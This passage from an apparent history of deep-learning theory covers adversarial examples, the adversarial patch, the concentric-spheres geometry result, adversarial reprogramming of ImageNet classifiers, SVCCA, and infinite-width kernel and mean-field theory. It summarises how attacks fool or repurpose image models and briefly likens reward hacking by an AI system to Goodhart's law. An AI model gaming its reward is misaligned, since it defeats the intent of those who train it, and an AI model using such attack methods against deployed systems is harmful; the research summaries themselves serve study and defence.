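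Gilmer is a clearer link, because he went on from trainable depth to adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could change a correctly classified photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and the network would give it a different label. A simple way to do this is

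$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right),$$

where $x$ is the image, $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. This reverses gradient descent. The attacker uses the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the weights, and moves every pixel a little to raise the loss. Small changes add up when there are many inputs. In a linear model with 1,000 weights of size 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the output by 1.

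It is debatable whether research on adversarial examples counts as alignment work. Amodei and colleagues classed attacks on AI systems as security, a related topic outside their five problems. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also treated the subject mainly as security, and complained that most papers on defences studied toy games. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, can crop the picture to get past an automatic filter. The viewers won't mind, so a defence against invisible changes is of little use. But the paper also describes adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it. Reward hacking, one of the five problems, has the same structure, except that the AI system does the optimizing.

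Members of the two groups also co-wrote one paper, *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Its co-authors include Gilmer and Dandelion Mané, who is very probably the Dan Mané of the safety agenda. The team designed a printed sticker that makes image classifiers label a scene as a toaster, and optimized it for average success over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. One classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labeled the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence.

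### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether the geometry of the data could cause adversarial examples, which had mostly been attributed to a flaw in the network or its training. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is better known by its earlier title, "Adversarial Spheres".

They invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 centred on the origin and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network has to classify each point by its sphere. Checking whether a point's distance from the origin is above or below 1.15 would solve the task perfectly.

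The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by repeatedly moving a point in the direction that raised the loss and rescaling it to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist.

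To see how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby, the team also trained one whose nonlinearity squares its input. After a rotation of the input into coordinates $z_i$, this network computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the result is positive. It is perfect exactly when every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect solution. With a million training points, most of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the range (the paper gives 325 in one place and 394 in another). Yet the estimated error rate was somewhere between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.

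The central limit theorem explains this. Suppose the coefficients average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About half of them are then wrong, but a random point on the inner sphere mixes all 500, so the sum is close to 0.8. By the paper's formula, the sum is almost nine standard deviations short of the boundary. An attacker can move the point towards the directions whose coefficients are above 1, where the errors no longer cancel.

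In another run, the team started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss continued to fall, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the team could again find errors using the attack. This result seems to me the most relevant to safety.

 Ordinary training rewards a good average, and here it created rare failures that had not been there before.

### A small error rate and a short distance

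The paper's theorem applies to every possible classifier of the spheres. Let $E$ be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, $p$ the accuracy there, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction $p$ of a bell curve lies.

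The proof considers errors that cover a fixed area of the sphere and finds the arrangement that puts them as far as possible from everything else. By an isoperimetric inequality from 1977, that arrangement is a round cap at one pole. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$, and in high dimensions each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, and even a small cap reaches almost down to it. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts only 0.10 above the equator, while the pole is at 1.

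| Error rate | $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | Largest average distance, $n = 500$ | Largest average distance, $n = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.023 |

The error rate must fall a hundred-thousandfold for the distance to slightly more than double. The team compared the formula with 60 trained networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the maximum, and an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved much like the simple squaring network. The very accurate ReLU network did somewhat worse than the geometry required, with a distance of 0.18 compared with the 0.23 in the last row.

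Physicists know the bell-curve step from the theory of gases. If the total energy of a gas is fixed, the squares of the velocity components have a fixed sum. The state of the gas is therefore a point on a sphere with an enormous number of dimensions, and each component follows a bell curve. Physicists are also familiar with estimates like the one for the squaring network's error rate, which adds up many small independent contributions. The isoperimetric inequality comes from pure mathematics, and the attacks are standard machine learning methods.

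### From spheres to photographs

The theorem may reveal little about photographs, which don't lie evenly on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tested this objection on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and largely conceded it. They constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the images but is, on average, 6.59 away from an image. To do this, they put all the errors beyond a flat boundary in the direction in which the digits vary most, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in every direction. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, much closer than the geometry of the digits requires. A network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks reached about 5.0 with an error rate of 1.4%, so robustness can improve without better accuracy.

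They still thought the spheres might be informative. Image classifiers also make mistakes on photographs with heavy random noise, which suggests that adversarial errors and ordinary errors are related. They argued that even if a similar theorem held for photographs, defence would still be possible, but it would require models that make fewer errors overall.

Other researchers soon developed the geometry further. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended the isoperimetric argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and acknowledged that the sphere may be a less relevant case. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attributed adversarial examples to the many directions that lead away from the data when it occupies only a low-dimensional part of the space. That can't explain the errors on the spheres, because the attack there stayed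 on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solved the spheres task almost perfectly with a modest number of examples. Its method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are nearly always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart. The result is consistent with the theorem, which allows a classifier to be robust if it makes almost no errors.

Researchers still disagreed about the cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) drew a reply titled "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". In July 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* still presented the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, and said the bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

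### Reprogramming an image classifier

Most attacks try to cause a mistake. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, tried to make a network do a different job without changing its weights. They used six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They placed a small image $\tilde{X}$, such as a handwritten digit, in the centre of a larger one and filled the border with a learned pattern:

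$$X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + \tanh(W \odot M).$$

Here $W$ holds the adjustable pixels and $M$ is zero in the centre, so the pattern stays in the border. The attacker also decides what the old labels mean. If the new task is to count squares, the first ten ImageNet classes stand for the numbers one to ten. Gradient descent then adjusts $W$, and the same border works for every image in the new task.

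The reprogrammed networks counted squares with at least 97% accuracy and recognized new MNIST digits with 95% to 98% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was only 59% to 69%. Shuffling the pixels of the digits, which removes any resemblance to photographs, made little difference. Training a network to resist ordinary adversarial examples didn't protect it from reprogramming.

The attack relies on nonlinearity. In a linear model, the border would add the same constant to the output for every image, which could favour one label but not change how the model processes the centre. Training also mattered, since five of the six networks reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on MNIST with random weights, though the sixth reached 93%. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reports that success depends on the average input gradient, which is larger when the gradients for different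 inputs point in similar directions. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) re-examined whether random networks are vulnerable, and called it largely a mystery when and why the attack works.

### Comparing representations with SVCCA

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether two layers have learned the same thing. Two networks can store the same information in different combinations of neurons, so comparing layers neuron by neuron doesn't work. The researchers instead recorded each neuron's output on $m$ examples and treated these outputs as a vector with $m$ entries. They represented a layer as the space spanned by its neurons' vectors.

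The method first uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each layer's outputs vary most, keeping enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the combinations of these directions that correlate most strongly between the two layers. The average of these correlations measures how similar the layers are. Without the first step, a layer with 50 matching directions and 150 directions of noise would get the same correlations as one whose other 150 directions carry useful information.

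In a layer of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, 25 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy. Layers near the input settled into their final form first, so the team could stop updating them early and save computation. In an ImageNet network, information about fire trucks appeared in earlier layers than information about particular dog breeds. Interpretability, the branch of safety research that tries to explain what happens inside a model, also studies what trained networks represent. Amodei and colleagues listed this kind of transparency as another topic related to theirs.

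### What these papers took from the theory

The overlap in authorship is considerable, and the overlap in theory is small.

| Work | Subject | Authors who also wrote on signal propagation | Wide-network theory cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Comparing layers | Maithra Raghu, Gilmer, Sohl-Dickstein | None |
| Brown and colleagues | Adversarial sticker | Gilmer | None |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Concentric spheres | Gilmer, Schoenholz, Raghu | None |
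| Elsayed and colleagues | Reprogramming | Sohl-Dickstein | Expressive power of depth; infinite-width limit |

The spheres theorem could not depend on signal propagation, because it holds for any classifier, including one that isn't a neural network. But the team thanked Ganguli, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein for discussions, so the theorists knew about the work and probably influenced it informally. SVCCA and the signal-propagation equations both measure similarity, but SVCCA compares two layers across a real dataset, while the equations compare two inputs inside a random network.

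Elsayed and colleagues came closer to using the theory. They described their attack's failure on networks with random weights as surprising, citing results that infinitely wide networks can perform tasks without specially trained intermediate layers. They suggested that the random weights might have been badly scaled. Signal-propagation theory predicts which scales work, so they could have repeated the attack on networks with critically scaled weights, but the paper reports no such experiment.

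*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017), which Schoenholz wrote with three other Google Brain researchers, is a stronger candidate for dependence. The paper measured how many additional errors an attack causes as its size $\epsilon$ grows. For small attacks, the number rose roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$ (as a power of $\epsilon$ with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3) in linear models, large image classifiers and even networks trained on random labels.

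They explained this with what they called a mean-field theory. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let $\Delta_{12}$ be the gap between the top two scores, and let $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ be the rates at which an attack changes them. The attack succeeds at about

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{\Delta_{12}}{\langle\Gamma_2\rangle - \langle\Gamma_1\rangle},$$

where the brackets mean that an average over the dataset replaces the value for each image. If small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the number of images whose label changes. That gives an exponent of 1, close to the measurements.

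Cubuk and colleagues cited the papers on expressivity and trainable depth as earlier successes of similar approximations. They borrowed only this style of approximation. They averaged over images in trained networks, whereas the signal-propagation papers averaged over random weights, and they used neither the variance recursion nor $\chi$. They also concluded that high dimensionality does not cause adversarial examples, but two months later Schoenholz co-authored the spheres paper, which proposed that it does.

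## Infinitely wide networks as kernels, 2017 to 2020

Signal-propagation theory follows one or two inputs through a random network. In 2017 theorists at Google Brain began using the theory's equations to describe the whole function that an infinitely wide network computes, and by 2019 they could also calculate how gradient descent changes that function. In both descriptions, the network acts as a kernel method. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts from these similarities alone. To label a new photograph, it compares the photograph with every training example and combines their labels.

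### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Radford Neal found the starting point in 1994, for networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(h_j(x)),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$ and the output weights $v_j$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. For a fixed input, the central limit theorem makes the output Gaussian as $n$ grows, as it did for the single neuron earlier. For two inputs, the pair $(f(x), f(x'))$ is a sum of $n$ independent random pairs, so it becomes jointly Gaussian, and the same goes for any finite number of inputs. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, so the kernel describes it completely:

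$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))\right].$$

A second hidden layer breaks this argument. Its neurons all receive signals from the same random first layer, so the terms in the next sum are no longer independent. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) avoided the difficulty by making the first layer infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. Once the first layer is infinite, the pre-activations in the second are exactly Gaussian and uncorrelated, which for jointly Gaussian variables means independent. The central limit theorem then applies again, and each layer's kernel follows from the previous one:

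$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\right],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from $K^{l-1}$. If the two inputs are the same, this is the variance recursion of Poole and colleagues. For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

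In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), most of them at Cambridge, proved the result for hidden layers that all grow together, possibly at different rates. This is more realistic than widening one layer at a time, which nobody does in practice. It is also harder to prove, because at any finite width a layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and the error could affect the layers after it. An earlier version of their paper, submitted to the same conference as the Google Brain team's paper, needed ReLU and particular growth rates. The later proof requires only that the nonlinearity grow no faster than linearly. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues also gave a second derivation that does not depend on the order of the limits.

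The correspondence makes it possible to predict without training a network. The random network serves as a prior belief about the right function, and Bayes' rule updates it on the training inputs $X$ and labels $y$. The average prediction is

$$\bar f(x) = K(x,X)\left[K(X,X) + \sigma_\epsilon^2 I\right]^{-1} y,$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. The 2017 paper compared this formula with fully connected networks trained by gradient descent. The best ReLU kernel reached 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and the best trained network 98.6%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 55.7% and 53.1%, both poor for the time, since fully connected networks ignore the layout of an image. The authors noted that they saw no clear advantage from the trained networks' ability to learn their own representations. The kernel worked best near criticality, as the work on trainable depth would suggest.

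The formula also gives a variance for every prediction, and this variance correlated strongly with the actual error. The authors suggested using it to predict when a model will fail in critical applications.

### The neural tangent kernel

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayes' rule. The kernel for that case came from academic researchers, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Take the loss to be half the sum of the squared errors. With small steps, each weight $\theta_p$ changes at the rate

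$$\frac{d\theta_p}{dt} = -\eta\sum_i \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output for any input $x$ changes by the slope with respect to each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all weights:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

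$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs are similar under it if the same changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction, so training on one also changes the output for the other.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the output for input 2 has slopes of 1 and 0.8 with respect to the two active weights and zero with respect to the others, so $\Theta(2,2) = 1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. With an error of −0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, the kernel predicts a rise of about 0.098, to 0.498. The actual step took the output to 0.504. The 0.006 difference arises because the output depends on the product of the two weights and both moved, which changed the kernel during the step.

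At finite width, the equation is exact for very small steps but hard to use, because $\Theta$ starts out random and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width the initial kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the initial weights, and that the kernel then stays constant during training.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), all at Google Brain, worked out what this means for the weights. They replaced the network by its straight-line approximation around the initial weights:

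$$f^{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f_0(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\left(\theta_p-\theta_p(0)\right).$$

This model is linear in the weights but not in the input. Its slopes never change, so $\Theta$ is constant and the training equation has an exact solution. On the training set,

$$f_t(X) = y + e^{-\eta\Theta t}\left(f_0(X)-y\right),$$

and for a new input,

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\left(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\right)\left(f_0(X)-y\right).$$

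Suppose there are two training examples, each with a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to the other. The kernel matrix then has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The part of the error that the examples share shrinks as $e^{-3\eta t}$, and the difference between their errors shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$. At $\eta t = 1$, 5% of the shared part remains, compared with 37% of the difference. In large datasets too, the patterns that many similar examples share disappear from the error first. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to limit overfitting by stopping training early.

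In their 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues proved that, below a certain learning rate, the outputs of a network of width $n$ and its linear approximation stay within order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of each other throughout training. In one experiment, a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons learned to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images, and its outputs, loss and individual weights closely followed those of the linear model. The outputs of a much larger residual network trained on all 50,000 images also closely followed those of its linear model. The discrepancy shrank with width but grew with the size of the training set.

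### Why the output changes when the weights barely move

The solution seems paradoxical, because a network can fit its data while every weight stays almost where it began. A network with one hidden layer and a single number as input is enough to resolve this:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\phi(w_jx),$$

with every $a_j$ and $w_j$ of order 1 at initialization. The slope of the output is $\phi(w_jx)/\sqrt n$ with respect to $a_j$ and $a_j\phi'(w_jx)\,x/\sqrt n$ with respect to $w_j$. Both are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so gradient descent moves each weight by that order too. Each movement then changes the output by slope times movement, or order $1/n$. On a single training example these changes all have the same sign, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Adding up $n$ of them gives a change of order 1.

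| Width $n$ | Initial size of a weight | Movement of each weight | Effect of each movement on the output | Total change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

(The entries are orders of magnitude.) The kernel for this network is an average over neurons:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_j\left[\phi(w_jx)\,\phi(w_jx') + a_j^2\,\phi'(w_jx)\,\phi'(w_jx')\,xx'\right].$$

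The kernel of a network with $n$ hidden neurons is an average over those neurons, so when the network is wide, the law of large numbers makes the kernel nearly the same for different random initial weights. With a smooth nonlinearity, each term in the average changes by only order $1/\sqrt n$ during training, so the kernel hardly changes either.

In deeper networks, the weights between two hidden layers change even less. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST digits and found that these weights changed in proportion to $1/n$, while the input and output weights changed in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. There are $n^2$ weights between two hidden layers, so their small effects still add up to order 1.

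### The Neural Tangents library

Researchers at first had to derive the kernel for each new architecture by hand, which could take an experienced person weeks or months, according to *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019). Their free software library, mostly the work of Google Brain, automated the derivation. The user describes a network layer by layer, and the library translates each operation on signals into an operation on kernels. It then returns both an ordinary network and the kernels of its infinitely wide version. If no exact formula exists, it estimates the kernel by averaging over random finite networks.

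Novak and colleagues used the library to compare three infinitely wide architectures on CIFAR-10. Residual networks did best, followed by plain convolutional networks and then fully connected ones. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images. The library also made a much larger comparison practical.

### Finite and infinite networks compared

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, tested how well the infinite-width limit describes networks of ordinary size. They ran every experiment on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 training images, and checked the main claims on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional design flattened the final image into a list of numbers, and the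 other averaged over all positions (pooling). The finite networks in the table used a small learning rate and no regularization, to stay close to the theory.

| Architecture | Finite network | NTK | Gaussian-process kernel | Gaussian-process kernel with extra processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 73.2% |
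| Convolutional, pooled | 80.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 84.8% |

The kernels clearly outperformed the finite networks in the first two rows. For fully connected networks, they did so even after the team tuned the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and stopping time. Averaging the outputs of many trained networks closed the gap, so the finite networks did worse mainly because their predictions varied with the random starting weights.

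Kernels performed worse than the pooled convolutional networks, which are closest to what engineers used. The results in the last column also use shifted and mirrored copies of the images and rescaled pixels, so comparing them with the basic finite network is not fair. Averaging several pooled networks gave better results than the best kernels. Flattened convolutional networks also outperformed their kernels once the team combined weight decay with early stopping. Weight decay and large learning rates, both common in practice, break the correspondence with the kernel even in wide networks.

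Surprisingly, the Gaussian-process kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did better than the NTK. Both kernels required a lot of computation. One kernel for the pooled architecture took about 1,200 GPU-hours, because computing it meant comparing every pixel position in each image with every position in each of the others.

### No feature learning

The fixed kernel makes the theory solvable, but it is also the theory's central failure. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, pointed out that hyperparameters alone fix the kernel of an infinite Bayesian network, so the network cannot learn representations. The NTK is likewise independent of the training labels, so a network that learns to separate cats from dogs uses the same similarities between images as one that learns to separate indoor from outdoor scenes. Each hidden neuron responds to a given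 photograph the same way after training as before, so there is no feature learning in the sense of a changed internal representation. Jacot and colleagues noted that the lower layers still contribute to learning, because many tiny changes together affect the output.

Convolutional networks apply the same filters across an image, which should help them recognize a shifted object. In the infinite-width limit, networks without pooling lose this advantage because weight sharing no longer affects their output. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images in 2020, a wide flattened convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, whereas a narrow convolutional network with weight decay lost much less.

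Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that this linear behavior comes from a model's scale rather than its width. Almost any model behaves linearly if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the data. They named this lazy training. A widened VGG-11 image classifier reached 89.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime.

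That gap overstates the weakness of kernels. The lazy classifier reached only 61.0% on its own training images, because the linear problem was so badly conditioned that gradient descent progressed very slowly. In the 2020 comparison, a linearized pooled network had the same problem. Its test accuracy was still about 70% after more than ten million steps, while solving for the kernel's predictions exactly gave 77%. The exact kernels are therefore better evidence, and they show a smaller loss of accuracy that depends on the architecture.

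### The mean-field limit of two-layer networks

An infinitely wide network can learn features if its output is scaled differently. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, divided the sum over neurons by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$:

$$f(x) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma(x;\theta_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ holds all the weights of neuron $j$. They also raised the learning rate in proportion to $n$. Each weight can then move by order 1, each neuron changes the output by order $1/n$, and the total is again of order 1. At a width of 10,000, a typical weight moves by about 1 instead of 0.01, far enough to change what its neuron responds to.

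This is also called a mean-field limit, but it differs from the mean field theory of signal propagation, which describes random networks before training. Mei and colleagues treated the neurons as particles of a gas and followed their density $\rho_t(\theta)$ instead of the individual particles. With a constant step size, and time measured in suitable units, the density obeys

$$\partial_t\rho_t = 2\,\nabla\cdot\left(\rho_t\nabla\Psi\right), \qquad \Psi(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\sigma(x;\theta)\right] + \int\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(x;\theta)\,\sigma(x;\theta')\right]\rho_t(\theta')\,d\theta'.$$

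Every neuron moves downhill on $\Psi$. The first term pulls neurons towards weights whose response matches the labels, and the second pushes neurons apart when they duplicate one another. $\Psi$ changes as the neurons move, so the equation is nonlinear and much harder to solve than the NTK equation.

The team tested the equation on a task similar to the concentric spheres. A network of 800 neurons had to tell which of two Gaussian clouds each point in 40 dimensions came from. The clouds had the same centre but different spreads. The lengths of the neurons' weight vectors changed during training as the equation predicted.

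To compare the two scalings, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a three-neuron network with 100-dimensional inputs. As the width increased, networks with the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling generalized poorly, while those with the $1/n$ scaling kept a test error close to zero. The original mean-field theory covers only one hidden layer, and the training time it predicts may depend on the dimension of the data. µP later extended feature learning at infinite width to deep networks.

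### What alignment researchers could use

Alignment researchers can use the kernel limit as a solvable model of generalization. In this limit, a network's prediction for a new input is an explicit function of the training data, so researchers can calculate how changing a label would change predictions on other inputs. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can predict the average test error of linearized networks on real datasets. Linearized networks also reproduce double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. Later safety work used the neural tangent kernel for some of these purposes.

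However, the limit does not describe learned goals or internal concepts, because the hidden layers keep the same random features they had before training. If a model behaves well in training, a safety researcher may want to know whether it has learned the intended goal or another one that happens to produce the same behaviour. Answering that requires a theory of how training changes the network's internal representations. The mean-field limit does allow features to change, but in 2018 its solved examples were tasks like separating two clouds of points.

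There is little sign that the theorists had alignment in mind. In both the 2017 and 2020 papers, they thank Gamaleldin Elsayed, lead author of the work on adversarial reprogramming, for comments on drafts. The 2020 paper ends with the hope that better theory will "in a small way aid the engineering of safer" models. Its examples are self-driving cars and the electrical grid, where the concern is reliability rather than a system with the wrong aims.

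### Why theorists still use the limit

Simon and colleagues concede that the lack of feature learning suggests the NTK limit is not the right one to study, but still count linearized networks among the field's useful solvable models. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls NTK theory one of the most successful tools for analysing training and generalization, and stresses that it replaces a difficult non-convex problem with a convex one. The limit is a good baseline because it can be solved exactly. If a real network does better than its kernel, the difference measures what the limit leaves out, and theorists can start from the limit and add corrections for finite width.

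Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime during fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large dataset. The kernel then comes from the pretrained weights, so it already contains learned features, and only the later changes are approximately linear. This is the defence that matters most for alignment, because developers often use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. If the approximation holds, NTK equations could describe how training on some examples changes the model's responses to other requests, although they cannot explain how the model acquired its concepts.

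## Effective theory of finite networks at Google and Facebook, 2018 to 2023

Theorists can solve the kernel limit because it leaves out feature learning. In 2019 physicists at Google and Facebook tried to put some of it back while keeping the mathematics manageable. They used perturbation theory, the usual method in physics for a problem that differs slightly from one with a known solution. Astronomers, for example, first calculate a planet's orbit around the Sun alone, then correct it for the small pull of the other planets. The theorists started from the infinite-width solution and added corrections in powers of $1/n$, where $n$ is the width.

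### A correction that can be checked exactly

The textbook by Roberts and Yaida introduces the method with linear networks, which have no nonlinearity and can also be solved exactly. Suppose every layer has $n$ neurons, no biases and weights of variance $1/n$. The mean squared pre-activation $q$ is then the same in every layer. Now take two different neurons $j$ and $k$ in layer $l$ and define

$$F^l = \mathbb{E}\left[(h_j^l)^2\,(h_k^l)^2\right].$$

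The two neurons are not independent, because both receive the same signals from the layer below and tend to be large when those signals are large. If they were independent, $F^l$ would equal $q^2$.

Once the signals in layer $l$ are fixed, the pre-activations in the next layer are independent Gaussian variables whose variance is the average of the $n$ squared signals. So $F^{l+1}$ is the mean square of that average, which is a sum over $n^2$ pairs of neurons, divided by $n^2$. The $n^2-n$ pairs of different neurons contribute $F^l$ each. The $n$ pairs that match a neuron with itself contribute $3F^l$ each, because the fourth power of a Gaussian variable averages three times its squared variance. Adding these up gives

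$$F^{l+1} = \left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)F^l, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F^L = \left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)^{L-1}q^2.$$

For ten layers, $(1+2/n)^9 = 1 + 18/n + 144/n^2 + \dots$, and perturbation theory keeps the first few terms.

| Width | Infinite-width value of $F/q^2$ | With the $1/n$ term | With the $1/n^2$ term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.018 | 1.01814 | 1.01814 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.194 | 1.195 |
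| 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.24 | 5.16 |

The first correction is $2(L-1)/n$, so it grows with the depth $L$ and shrinks with the width $n$. One correction is enough at width 1,000, but at width 10 even two corrections leave out almost a fifth of the answer.

The difference $F - q^2$ is a fourth-order cumulant. The first two cumulants of a distribution are its mean and covariance, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. Some alignment theorists later used cumulants to study single networks.

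### Yaida's non-Gaussian priors

Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, extended this calculation to any nonlinearity. At finite width the Gaussian-process prior becomes slightly non-Gaussian, and Yaida, then at Facebook, calculated how the deviation builds up from layer to layer. The first layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian at any width. For one input and layers of equal width, write the leading part of $F^l - (q^l)^2$ as $V^l/n$. His recursion then reduces to

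$$V^{l+1} = \sigma_w^4\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\phi(h)^2\right] + s^2\,V^l, \qquad s = \frac{dq^{l+1}}{dq^l},$$

where $h$ is Gaussian with variance $q^l$. The first term is the new randomness that each layer adds because it has finitely many neurons. The second carries forward the fluctuations from earlier layers, and $s$ measures how strongly a change in the size of the signal affects the next layer.

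For ReLU at its critical setting, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $s = 1$. The squared output $\phi(h)^2$ has mean $q/2$ and mean square $3q^2/2$, so its variance is $5q^2/4$. Each layer adds $\sigma_w^4 = 4$ times this variance, or $5q^2$, to $V$, compared with $2q^2$ in a linear network.

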